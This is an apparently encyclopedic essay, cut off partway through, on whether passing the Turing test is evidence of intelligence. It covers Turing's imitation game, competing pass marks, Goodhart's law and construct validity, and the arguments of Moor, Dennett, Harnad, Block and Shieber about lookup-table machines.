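# Does passing an imitation test show intelligence? The Turing test, Goodhart's law and benchmark validity

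## The imitation game and the question of what a pass shows

The Turing test is a way of judging a machine's intelligence by its conversation. A person exchanges written messages with an unseen machine and an unseen human, and tries to work out which is which. The more often people take the machine for the human, the better it has done. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 and called it the imitation game. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have argued ever since over whether a machine could do well at it without being intelligent. The argument became practical once language models, programs trained on very large amounts of human writing, began to fool people in experiments.

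Much of the disagreement arises because Turing was less definite than popular accounts suggest about what counts as passing and what a pass would show.

### The game and the question it replaced

Turing (1950) began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with a parlour game for three people: a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C) of either sex. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and must say at the end which is the man. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth, though insisting that she is the woman would not help, since the man can write the same thing. All messages are written, ideally sent by teleprinter, so that the players' voices don't reveal which is which.

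Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as in the game between the man and the woman. He wrote that this question replaces "Can machines think?"

A few commentators take the opening literally and conclude that the machine has to pass for a woman. Jack Copeland (2004), in his introduction to the paper in *The Essential Turing*, thinks this unlikely, because Turing gives the part of B to a man later in the paper and, in a radio discussion two years afterwards, describes the machine as pretending to be a man. Most readers agree with Copeland. In the version now used, the interrogator questions two hidden witnesses (Turing's word), one human and one machine. "Turing test" has become the name for any version in which a machine tries to pass for human.

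Turing described another version of the test in *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (1952), a discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite that the BBC broadcast in January 1952. In this version, a jury questions one witness at a time, sometimes a man and sometimes a machine. According to the summary of the discussion, the machine has to deceive a "considerable proportion" of the jury. Proudfoot (2024) points out in *The Turing Test* that Turing saw a weakness in this arrangement: jurors afraid of looking foolish might answer "machine" every time. They can't do this when they question two witnesses side by side and have to say which one is the machine.

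Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" partly because of its wording. If the meaning of "machine" and "think" comes from ordinary usage, an opinion poll could settle the question, and he found that absurd. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) reports that he had just come from two rambling seminars on mind and machine at Manchester in 1949. A standard dictionary of the time applied "machine" to a person who acts from habit, without intelligence, so ordinary usage had already ruled out a thinking machine. One participant in the seminars quoted that definition against him.

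Turing's other reasons concerned the game itself. It separates intellectual from physical abilities, so a machine is not penalized for having no skin or for doing badly in a beauty contest. It also lets the interrogator raise almost any subject. In Turing's sample questions, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move.

Turing called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Yet on the same page he conceded that he could not drop it altogether, because people would disagree about whether the new question was a fair substitute, as they have for more than seventy years.

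### Three ways to score the game

In the paper's best-known forecast, Turing said he believed that in about fifty years programmers would be able to make computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (roughly 125 megabytes) play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. The machine would therefore fool the interrogator at least 30% of the time.

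Turing was predicting how far engineers would get by about the year 2000. He did not set a rule that a machine which fools 30% of interrogators can think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the percentage and the length of the conversation as adjustable settings of the test, which Turing fixed only for his prediction. In the 1952 broadcast, he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine would stand a chance with no questions barred, as Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. He may have changed his mind in the two years between the forecasts, but the two dates are easier to reconcile if fooling 30% of interrogators was an intermediate stage rather than the final goal.

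Mistaking Turing's forecast for a pass mark is understandable. Turing wrote that the only satisfactory support for the forecast would come from waiting until the end of the century and then doing the experiment. The forecast is also the only passage with numbers in it, which is why, as Gonçalves notes, the organisers of practical contests took it up. In 2014 the organisers of one such event announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed after it fooled 33% of the judges. The forecast's 30% figure is still used as a pass mark. *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025) calls it "Turing's original benchmark", although the study involved no conversation. Visitors to a science festival read critiques of artworks and judged whether a person or a machine had written them.

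Copeland takes the pass mark from Turing's opening question instead, so he treats the game between the man and the woman as part of the scoring. Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, gives the rule that the machine does well if it fools the interrogator at least as often as the man does. To apply it, an experimenter has to run both games many times and compare how often the interrogator is wrong in each. Nobody knows in advance how hard it is to deceive a determined questioner about what one is, so the man-and-woman game measures that difficulty with players whom everyone already accepts as thinking beings.

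Hardly anyone has measured how often a man fools the interrogator in the man-and-woman game. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) reports 37 such games, played with no time limit at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Proudfoot is one of the team, and Copeland advised on the interpretation. The interrogators were right in 16 games, or 43%, so the men fooled them 57% of the time. On Copeland's reading, that is the rate a machine has to match. The estimate is rough because there were so few games, and the 95% confidence interval for the interrogators' accuracy runs from 28% to 59%.

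The 50% standard, on which a machine passes if interrogators do no better than chance, is more common than either. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, prefer it to the 30% mark because it matches what people mean by being unable to tell a machine from a human. It is also easier to run, since it needs no second game. Its weakness is that interrogators who guess at random, or an experiment with too few games, will also produce a result near 50%. Jones and Bergen dealt with this by including ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and would count a pass only if interrogators could reliably spot ELIZA but not the newer machine.

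*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) also treats 50% as a ceiling, because no machine should outperform humans at seeming human, so a higher figure means something went wrong with the experiment. That seems too quick, since an imitator can play to the interrogator's expectations while the person being imitated just answers the questions. The Canterbury men may have done this, though their 57% is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

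Whether a machine passes depends on the pass mark. A machine that fools interrogators 40% of the time over many games passes if the forecast is the pass mark, but fails by the 50% standard and by the Canterbury figure. Turing also didn't set the length of the conversation or the number of games. A report that a machine "passed the Turing test" is therefore incomplete unless it includes all three details.

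### What a test result stands for

Test results can mislead us about people as well as machines. An optician who wants to know how sharply someone sees asks them to read letters off a chart. Sharp sight is the *target property*, the thing she wants to measure. Reading the bottom line is the *proxy*, the observable result she uses in its place. A patient with poor sight who has memorised the letters gets a *false pass*, which is a pass without the target property. A *false fail* is a fail despite having the target property, as when a patient with sharp sight can't name the letters because they never learned the alphabet.

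*Construct validity*, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which a score supports claims about the property that the test is said to measure. It depends on the claim as much as on the test. Reading a given line of an eye chart might be good evidence that someone can read road signs by day but poor evidence that they see well at night. Validity can also change with circumstances. Few people bother to memorise an eye chart, but more would if a job depended on it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target.

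In the imitation game, the target property is intelligence (Turing wrote "thinking", but most of the literature treats the two words as roughly equivalent). The proxy is the interrogators' verdict. A false pass occurs when a machine fools them without being intelligent, and a false fail occurs when they correctly identify an intelligent machine as a machine. Understanding and sentience are further target properties, and a pass could be decent evidence of intelligence but almost no evidence of sentience.

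Turing recognized that a machine that thinks could fail his test. He asked whether machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and he called this objection "a very strong one". He replied only that nobody need worry about it if a machine can play the game well. A machine that passes without thinking is a harder problem for him, because his proposal depends on what a pass shows.

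### Definition, guarantee or evidence

Some people have taken the game to define intelligence, so that being intelligent simply means doing well in it, but this reading fits poorly with what Turing said. French (2000), in *The Turing Test: The First 50 Years*, credits Turing with an "operational definition of thinking", meaning a definition by way of a procedure. Such a definition would make false passes and false fails impossible by definition. Copeland points out that Turing called the game a "criterion" and accepted that a thinking machine might fail it, which no definition could allow. In the 1952 broadcast Turing said, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking."

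A weaker claim is that a pass guarantees intelligence, though an intelligent thing might still fail. The usual counterexample is a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, which converses by retrieving stored replies from an enormous table. If such a machine is even conceivable, and is not intelligent, then a pass does not logically guarantee intelligence. Copeland replies that Turing needed the guarantee to hold only in the actual world, where nobody could store such a table or search it in a reasonable time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that showing one kind of fake is physically impossible does not show that every kind is.

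The most modest claim is that a pass is *evidence* of intelligence. On this reading, false passes can happen, and the strength of the evidence depends on how often they do. A long run of successes against varied and skilful interrogators is strong evidence, while one lucky five-minute game provides little. Later findings can also overturn the conclusion. The philosopher James Moor, who defended this reading, gave the example of a machine that passes but is later found to have been operated remotely by a human.

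Proudfoot also rejects the evidence reading, at least as an interpretation of Turing. In a 1948 report, Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept" and wrote that whether we see it in something depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. If he meant this fully, a machine's intelligence is not a fact independent of how people respond to it, so a pass cannot be evidence of such a fact. Proudfoot may well be right about Turing, but other people can use his test without sharing that view, and most of those who argue over the test assume that a machine either is or isn't intelligent, whatever an interrogator thinks.

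An objection may refute one of these claims without refuting the others. A machine that never lies would be exposed as soon as an interrogator asked whether it was a machine, however intelligent it was. This refutes the definition but not the guarantee or the claim about evidence. The lookup machine, if it is possible and unintelligent, refutes both the definition and the strict guarantee, but because nobody can build it, it does not make the passes of real machines less informative. To weaken the claim about evidence, a critic has to show that unintelligent machines that people could actually build would pass often enough to matter. That depends on facts about the machines, the interrogators and the people who prepare the machines for the game.

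Defenders of the test hold that a long, open conversation with a suspicious questioner is so hard to fake that success is good evidence of intelligence. Block and others reply that intelligence depends on how a machine produces its answers, which a questioner cannot tell from the answers alone. Critics who start from Goodhart's law accept that conversation may once have been a fair sign of intelligence, but argue that it stops being one when people build machines to pass the test. Others think the game measures likeness to human beings, including their quirks and weaknesses, rather than intelligence.

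## The view that passing is good evidence of intelligence

People who treat a pass as evidence of intelligence usually begin with how we judge each other. We cannot observe other people's thoughts, but we assume they have them, largely because of what they say and do. Anyone who accepts conversation as evidence of thought in people but not in machines has to explain the difference.

### Judging other people by what they say

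Turing made this argument against Geoffrey Jefferson, the neurosurgeon who later joined him in the BBC discussion. In a 1949 lecture, Jefferson had said that a machine could not equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt" and knew that it had written it. He did not count merely signalling a feeling, which he called "an easy contrivance".

Turing replied that, on the strictest version of this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same standard, each of us could be sure only of our own thinking, a position known as solipsism. Turing granted that solipsism might be "the most logical view to hold". But it makes discussion difficult, so people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He expected Jefferson to accept the imitation game as a test rather than become a solipsist.

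He also pointed out that examiners already use the game, without the human competitor, in oral examinations (*viva voce*) to find out whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". Turing imagined an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet, which begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison, the machine answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

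Each question here builds on the answer before it, which makes the examination hard to prepare for. A candidate can memorise a sonnet, and even a commentary on it, without foreseeing a question about Mr Pickwick. Turing took Jefferson's "easy contrivance" to mean something like a machine that plays a recording of someone reading a sonnet. He doubted that Jefferson would apply the phrase to answers as satisfactory and sustained as these.

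The comparison with people is weakened by the fact that conversation is only part of our evidence that other people think. The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* objects that we credit people with thought first because they are visibly human, and only then because they reply coherently. We also know that they share our biology and evolutionary history. Kaas (2023), in *Transcendence*, finds such reasons chauvinistic. He argues that if an alien passed the test, we probably shouldn't deny that it thinks, even though it shares neither our ancestry nor our biology.

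The alien is a good reason not to *require* shared biology, but shared biology can still be some evidence that a neighbour thinks. We still regard a feverish man who talks nonsense as a thinking being, but we don't start by presuming that a machine is one. Oral examinations are a limited model for the test for a similar reason, since the examiner already knows that the candidate can think and only wants to know whether she understands the subject. Examiners also have much more experience of how students bluff than of how a machine might.

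So the other-minds argument makes it hard to dismiss conversation as irrelevant to whether a machine is intelligent, but a sceptic can still reasonably ask for more conversation from a machine than from a person.

### Moor's inductive argument

Moor (1976), in *An analysis of the turing test*, argued that passing the test is good but fallible evidence that a machine thinks. Our knowledge that other people think is inductive, meaning that we infer it from what we observe and could be wrong. Moor proposed to judge machines in the same way. He still held this view in *The Status and Future of the Turing Test* (2001), where he again rejected the idea that the test defines intelligence.

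An obvious worry is that the interrogator doesn't know what is going on inside the machine. According to Kaas, Moor accepted that evidence about a machine's internal workings could overturn the conclusion that it thinks. If engineers open up a machine that has passed and find the lookup machine that Ned Block describes in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, they should withdraw the verdict. But Moor denied that we need evidence about internal workings before we can draw the conclusion, because that requirement would also rule out most of what we believe about other people. Hardly anyone has seen a scan of a friend's brain, and people attributed thoughts to each other long before they knew what brains were for.

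Moor's distinction justifies drawing a conclusion before looking inside the machine, but it gives no reason not to look. Similarly, a jury can convict on good testimony even though a later DNA test might clear the defendant, but if a DNA sample is readily available, the jury should ask for it. Looking inside the machine may not settle much, because Turing deliberately allowed for machines that work although their builders can't satisfactorily describe how.

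Moor treated other tests in the same way. He thought their results might overturn a verdict based on the conversation but weren't needed to reach one. Questions could probe such a wide range of activities, in his view, that calling the Turing test "only one test" was misleading. Kaas disagrees. Because human thought has many dimensions, he would take a pass as evidence of a certain kind of intelligence and look for more before concluding that a machine thinks like a human. He mentions AlphaZero, a program that plays chess, Go and shogi intelligently but can't hold a conversation. AlphaZero is clearly a false fail, an intelligent program that would fail the test, but it doesn't support Kaas's point much. For that he needs a machine that converses well and is poor at everything else.

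According to Shieber's *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the philosopher D. F. Stalker objected in 1978 that Moor's argument was an inference to the best explanation of the machine's behaviour. Stalker thought a better explanation was that the machine is following a computational procedure. Moor replied that intelligence explains the behaviour at least as well. The two explanations don't obviously compete, since the firing of nerve cells also explains a friend's conversation, and we don't conclude that the friend isn't thinking. Stalker's objection would be stronger if the procedure produced good conversation and nothing else.

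Proudfoot complains that, on Moor's reading, we learn nothing from the test about what intelligence is, except that success in the game indicates it. That seems right, but we can still use the test as evidence of intelligence, just as we can use a smoke alarm to detect fire without learning from it what fire is.

### Why an unrestricted conversation is hard to fake

In 1637 Descartes argued that a machine might utter words but could never arrange them into a sensible answer to whatever anyone said to it, "as the dullest of men can do". The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in his foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2008), suggests that Turing may have borrowed the test from Descartes. The word "whatever" is important because an interrogator can raise any subject, change it without warning and follow up any answer.

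Dennett's *Can Machines Think?* (1985, reprinted in 2004) builds the main defence of the test on the claim that nothing could win an unrestricted game without also being able to do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things. One of his examples is a pair of sentences from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In the first, a committee denies a group a parade permit because "they" advocated violence, and in the second, because "they" feared violence. Changing the verb changes "they" from the group to the committee. The grammar is the same in both, so a reader has to know something about committees and parades to tell who is meant. A machine facing an unrestricted interrogator needs that sort of knowledge about every subject that might come up.

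Dennett compared the game to a quick test for great cities. A city counts as great if, on a day chosen at random, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat *quenelles de brochet à la Nantua* (pike dumplings in a crayfish sauce) for lunch. None of these makes a city great, but a city with all of them almost certainly has a great deal else, so the visitor needn't check everything. A small town could cheat by hiring some musicians, a few athletes and a chef, and renting a Rembrandt. Dennett couldn't imagine why a town would want to do this, but the test would be less reliable if passing it were worth money.

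The same reasoning answers an objection from the philosopher Keith Gunderson, who in 1964 compared Turing to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" when all it does is suck up dust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that conversation draws on many separate abilities, including memory, simple arithmetic, and some grasp of national politics and the rules of games. It says it is "inconceivable" that a machine could be startlingly good at the imitation game but bad at every other task.

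Passing an imitation test is better evidence of some abilities than of others. When an interrogator asks for a sum or a chess move, the written reply is the performance itself. A reply about how to ride a bicycle is only a description, which someone who has never ridden one could give.

Dennett's argument depends on the interrogator's freedom, so he warned against restricted versions of the test. A well-known example is PARRY, a program from the early 1970s that imitated a patient with paranoia. Psychiatrists could not reliably tell its interviews from those of real patients. Dennett did not accept this as a pass of Turing's test, because the psychiatrists had asked the questions they would ask patients and had not been trying to expose a machine. Paranoia also made the program's evasive answers and abrupt changes of subject seem plausible.

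Dennett was more worried about informal, restricted tests, in which people try out a system on a few questions within its speciality, get good answers, and assume that it understands far more than it does. People judge each other this way all the time, usually without much harm, because a person who talks sensibly about one subject generally has common sense about others, whereas a specialised program may have none.

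### Harnad's case for testing actions as well as words

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thinks even unrestricted conversation is too narrow a test. In *Minds, Machines and Turing* (2001), he calls the usual test T2, or the "pen-pal" version. In T3, the robotic version, the machine also has to deal with objects, events and people just as a human does. Both tests have to last a lifetime if need be, and involve many people. Harnad considers fooling 70% of people on one occasion scientifically meaningless. He is also testing for more than intelligence. He wants to know whether the machine has a mind, meaning that it actually experiences something.

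One of Harnad's reasons is that there are always more ways to reproduce part of what a mind does than all of it. Many different mechanisms can play chess, but far fewer could also discuss a novel, cook dinner and comfort a child. Each added ability therefore rules out some mechanisms that only imitate intelligence.

Harnad's other reason is that he thinks words get their meaning from our contact with things, and that our ability to use language rests on our ability to perceive and handle what we talk about. Suppose a pen-pal encloses a photograph or a blue object and asks what the machine thinks of the colour. A computer without sensors cannot perceive the colour. Many current language models can take the photograph as input, though the object would still be a problem.

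Hauser (1993), in *Reaping the Whirlwind*, uses this last claim against an earlier version of Harnad's proposal. If language depends on robotic abilities, any machine that passes the conversational test must already have them, so the robotic test is unnecessary. Otherwise, the robotic test will fail machines that do understand. Hauser adds that requiring anything with a mind to pass the robotic test would exclude all other animals and might exclude people who are blind, deaf or paralysed.

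Hauser's dilemma is less damaging if we use the tests only as evidence. Even if good conversation depends on robotic abilities, an interrogator at a keyboard may miss their absence, which a direct check would catch. The robotic test will unfairly exclude more thinking things than the conversation test, but someone who draws no conclusion from a failure can accept that. For that person, passing the robotic test is better evidence of intelligence than passing the conversation test.

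Hauser has a better objection to Harnad's scepticism. Harnad wrote in the earlier paper that there is "no evidence" that anyone else has a mind, since each of us experiences only our own. Hauser asks how the robotic test can then be better evidence than the conversational one. He would rather reject the idea that minds are essentially private experience, and says that passing Turing's original test is strong evidence of thought.

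### How much a pass should change our minds

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way to state how good the evidence is. It is easiest to use with odds. If a machine has a 10% chance of being intelligent, the odds are 1 to 9. After a pass:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(pass if intelligent) ÷ P(pass if not intelligent)

The prior odds are the odds before the test and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The two probabilities are the rates at which intelligent and unintelligent machines pass, and the first divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*. If the ratio is 1, a pass does not change the odds.

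In an invented example, 100 out of 1,000 machines are intelligent, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. Intelligent machines pass 80% of the time and unintelligent ones 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.05, or 16, so passing raises the odds to 16 to 9. That is, 80 intelligent machines pass along with 45 of the 900 unintelligent ones, so a machine that passes has a 64% chance of being intelligent.

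Suppose that gaming raises the pass rate of the unintelligent machines to 60%. The same 80 intelligent machines pass, but so do 540 unintelligent ones. The likelihood ratio drops to about 1.3, and a machine that passes has only about a 13% chance of being intelligent. Passing is now almost no evidence of intelligence, even though the test hasn't changed.

By the same formula, a test can be useful even if most intelligent machines fail it. Suppose most intelligent machines think too differently from us to pass, so that only 8% of them do, compared with 0.5% of unintelligent ones. The ratio is still 16, so a pass raises the probability of intelligence from 10% to 64%. A failure lowers it only to about 9%.

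The conclusion also depends on the prior odds. Two people who agree on both pass rates can still disagree about the machine after the test if one of them thought intelligent machines far less likely to begin with. As Shieber notes, no number of passes will persuade someone who claims to have a proof that machines can't think. Their prior odds are zero, and multiplying zero by 16 gives zero.

By the same formula, two fully independent passes in the example would give a likelihood ratio of 16 × 16, or 256, and raise the probability to about 97%. Repetition is a good answer to the cognitive scientist Selmer Bringsjord's 1994 worry that an unintelligent machine might pass by luck.

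Shieber has calculated how quickly the chance of passing by luck falls as the number of questions grows. He imagines an interrogator who picks questions at random from all those she could ask, and says that a machine has a general capacity for conversation if it would answer at least half of all those questions sensibly. The probability that a machine without that capacity answers more than three-quarters of *k* randomly chosen questions sensibly is less than e^(−*k*/16). This limit is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and about 1 in 270,000 for 200.

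These figures only account for passing by luck. A trick that fools one interrogator will probably fool the next, so a second pass by the same trick adds very little evidence. Real interrogators also tend to ask similar questions rather than random ones, so a builder can prepare for them.

Inferring intelligence from a general capacity for conversation also takes a further step. Shieber says that people who accept the test think of intelligence like fluency in Italian. Someone who has spent an hour chatting in perfect Italian can't have been faking it. People who reject the test think of intelligence like a cold. A boy who wants a day off school can cough convincingly, but he doesn't have a cold unless he has the germ. If intelligence is like fluency, a machine that really can converse about anything is intelligent, but if it is like a cold, we still need to know how often something can converse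 that well without being intelligent.

Whether passing is good evidence of intelligence therefore depends on how rare false passes are. Turing's reason for thinking them rare is that follow-up questions expose rote learning, and Dennett's is that no system with only narrow abilities could get through an unrestricted conversation. Dennett called the test "plenty strong enough" and defied anyone to improve on it. These are good reasons to expect few false passes when skilled interrogators have plenty of time and can ask what they like, but much weaker ones when the game lasts five minutes and the interrogators make small talk.

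These are reasons to expect that unintelligent machines would rarely pass, but the rate still has to be measured. To measure it, an experimenter would need machines that everyone agrees are unintelligent. Jones and Bergen's ELIZA is one, but nobody built it to win the game. The relevant rate is the pass rate of the best unintelligent machines that people would actually enter.

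## The view that intelligence depends on how the answers are produced

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) defends *psychologism*, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could respond in exactly the same way to everything anyone might say to them, yet one could be fully intelligent while the other had no intelligence at all. Block opposes behaviourism, which holds that being intelligent is only a matter of what a thing does or could do. Nobody could build the lookup machine he describes, but he thinks we can learn something about intelligence from it.

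### From fooling a judge to a capacity for sensible replies

Block first makes the test harder to attack. In Turing's version, a critic can blame the interrogators. Some would recognise an intelligent machine by its "machinish" style and mark it down, while others would accept a machine with no intelligence. One version of ELIZA imitates a psychiatrist by looking for keywords, so that "My father is afraid of everybody" triggers one of its stock replies about fathers. The secretary of ELIZA's creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block thinks it is silly to let whether something thinks depend on how gullible people are.

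He therefore removes the judge. For the sake of argument, he grants the behaviourist that a "sensible" reply can be defined without mentioning intelligence or anything else mental, though he doubts that anyone can do this. Intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, would then be a disposition to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says.

Block also replaces "disposition" with "capacity". Someone who is paralysed, or who has decided to play dumb, is not disposed to reply sensibly but is still intelligent. They still have the capacity, but can't or won't use it. So Block sets out to refute the claim that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks.

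The standard objections to behaviourism don't refute this claim. A common one involves a perfect actor who shows every sign of pain without feeling any. The parallel case for intelligence would be someone who has none but pretends flawlessly to have it, and pretending that well seems to require intelligence. Block describes the lookup machine as a pretender that does so without intelligence. If it refutes the strengthened claim, it also refutes the cruder ones, and no behaviourist can answer it by asking for better judges or by attributing a pass to luck.

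### A machine that has stored every conversation

Typing speed and the number of keys are limited, so people could type only a finite, though enormous, number of different strings in an hour. Some of these strings read as conversations in which the second party talks sense. Block imagines a large and clever team writing all of those down. To keep the replies consistent, the team answers as his Aunt Bertha would.

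The judge's messages don't have to make sense. In Block's later textbook chapter, *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, the judge types "xyxyxyxyxyxyxy!" The programmers have prepared for this, and the machine, responding as the aunt, here called Bubbles, replies that her nephew warned her to expect weird messages.

The machine does very little. The interrogator types a remark, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second line, B. When the interrogator answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth line of one of them. It continues like this until the hour is up. In a second design, the conversations form a tree, with one reply under each possible opening remark, a branch for every possible response to that reply, and so on. Shieber notes that Claude Shannon and John McCarthy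 had sketched a similar machine in 1956.

If the team has made no mistakes, the machine can reply sensibly to anything anyone could type in an hour, so it has the capacity that was supposed to be intelligence. Yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation. He concludes that the capacity is not enough for intelligence, and that we also have to know how a system arrives at its replies.

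Block thinks a machine can have intelligence of its own, not just its programmers', if they build in general methods for learning and solving problems, because it can then find answers they never thought of. He doesn't require a machine to work as we do, and he would count Martians as intelligent even if their psychology turned out to be quite unlike ours. He claims only that one kind of processing, looking up stored lines, isn't intelligent. He says it lacks "richness", and he wishes he could say more about what richness is.

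He compares the machine to a man called Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with white on one board and black on the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. He plays brilliantly, but anyone who learns of the method stops admiring his chess.

Block argues in a footnote that the machine is unintelligent because its processing is elementary, and that it would be just as unintelligent if its tapes had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers. So although Jones and the machine both pass off other people's work as their own, in Block's view this is not what disqualifies them.

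### How large the table would be

Information theory gives a rough idea of the table's size. In 1951 Shannon studied how well people can guess the next letter of a printed English text from the letters before it, and concluded that each character carries roughly one bit of information. Each extra character therefore doubles the number of likely texts on average, because spelling, grammar and sense rule out most of the alternatives. This means there are about 2ⁿ likely conversations of *n* characters, counting both sides. That is about 10⁷² for 240 characters (some 48 words) and about 10¹⁵⁰ for 500 characters.

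One bit is a round number. The computer scientist Matt Mahoney gives Shannon's range as 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, which makes a huge difference to the total:

| Characters in the conversation | At 0.6 bits each | At 1 bit each | At 1.3 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 10⁴³ | 10⁷² | 10⁹⁴ |
| 500 | 10⁹⁰ | 10¹⁵⁰ | 10¹⁹⁶ |

These figures assume that people chat about as predictably as authors write, and that there are about as many sensible conversations as ordinary-looking stretches of English. The second assumption makes the estimated table too small, because the interrogator can type something that doesn't look like ordinary English.

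McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, calculates that there are about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ different messages of up to 500 characters, even if interrogators mostly keep to the 10,000 most common words. For an hour with 50 exchanges, he estimates that the tree of possible conversations has about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ nodes, though his figures multiply to nearer 10¹⁸⁴⁰⁰. Block estimated 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour, assuming 100 sentences of 20 words, each chosen from 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences. He called part of this estimate utterly arbitrary.

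The tree is much smaller than the full list of conversations because it holds only one reply to each message, so it branches only on what the interrogator types. If each side types half of the 500 characters, the tree needs about 2²⁵⁰ (10⁷⁵) branches instead of 10¹⁵⁰. But the same amount of storage can then cover conversations only twice as long.

### Shieber's argument from size

Block anticipated the objection that his machine was impossible. He replied that he was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and such a claim has to hold in every conceivable world, including worlds with different physics. If the claim were true, as Block puts it in the later chapter, an unintelligent machine that passes would be as impossible as a married bachelor. In 1981 he also speculated that the machine might be physically possible if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, but in the later chapter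 he says that it is only logically possible. Logical possibility is enough to count against the definition and the strict guarantee, but not against the claim that a pass is evidence of intelligence.

Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that the definition could be repaired by making intelligence the capacity to reply sensibly using a method whose resource needs don't grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block replied that this is a condition on what happens inside the machine, so anyone who adopts it has accepted psychologism. Shieber accepts the condition but argues that an interrogator can test for it through typed conversation alone.

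Shieber reverses Block's calculation, working from the size of the table to the length of the conversation. If every extra bit of conversation doubles the table, a store of *N* bits can cover only about log₂ *N* bits of conversation. To get a generous *N*, he assumes the whole universe is filled with storage, with one bit in every cube 10⁻³⁵ metres across, the scale below which physics allows no storage. This gives about 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰, and the base-2 logarithm of that is about 670. At one bit per character, a table the size of the universe would run out after 670 characters, or about 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. If the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the limit would rise to about 4,000 characters, or four minutes of talk.

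Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, estimates that a memorizing machine could pass a Turing test for at most about 37 seconds. Making the universe ten times older would add less than a second. Accounting for the time a reply takes to travel from where it is stored lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile, storing a terabit in every cubic centimetre, would last less than six seconds.

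These times are for speech, and people type more slowly. At 40 words a minute, 140 words take three and a half minutes, which is most of a five-minute game. If English carries only 0.6 bits per character, the 670 characters become about 1,100. So if the table may be as large as the universe, Shieber's argument doesn't clearly rule one out in a short typed game with few messages. It does rule one out in an hour-long test.

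A bigger difficulty is that the limit applies only to a table that covers every conversation. A small table would be enough if interrogators asked only what its builder expected. Shieber's answer again relies on interrogators choosing questions at random, which real interrogators don't do. Any table that fits in the universe would probably fail on random questions, because it could cover only a small share of all possible conversations.

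Block had proposed a smaller machine of this kind, with a fairly small number of trees and a set of tricks like ELIZA's. It would only need to do as well as ordinary people, who misread questions, get bored and ramble. McDermott thinks this is much harder than it sounds. Suppose the interrogator says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. A programmer can have the machine save the name and use one branch for all names, instead of storing a separate branch for each. This helps, but it barely reduces a table of 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ nodes. McDermott says that nobody has shown how to shrink the table enough without solving the main research problems of artificial intelligence.

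He seems right to put the burden of proof on anyone who says that a few tricks are enough. Each trick also makes the program less like a table. After enough of them, Block would need a new argument, because he could no longer say that the program obviously has the intelligence of a toaster.

Shieber grants Block's logical point, so he does not try to save the definition or the strict guarantee. Instead, he offers a guarantee against this one counterexample that holds in the actual world, with a tiny chance of error. He says that some other argument against the test might succeed. His reply is close to Copeland's, which is that nobody could store the table. Proudfoot reports that Copeland finds this reply suggested in Turing's 1952 broadcast. For someone who treats a pass as evidence, the bag of tricks is a more realistic worry than the table, and how often it would succeed depends on the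 interrogators.

### Whether the fault lies in the conversation

In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami accepts that the lookup machine is unintelligent, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner workings. He argues that Block's example actually supports a version of behaviourism.

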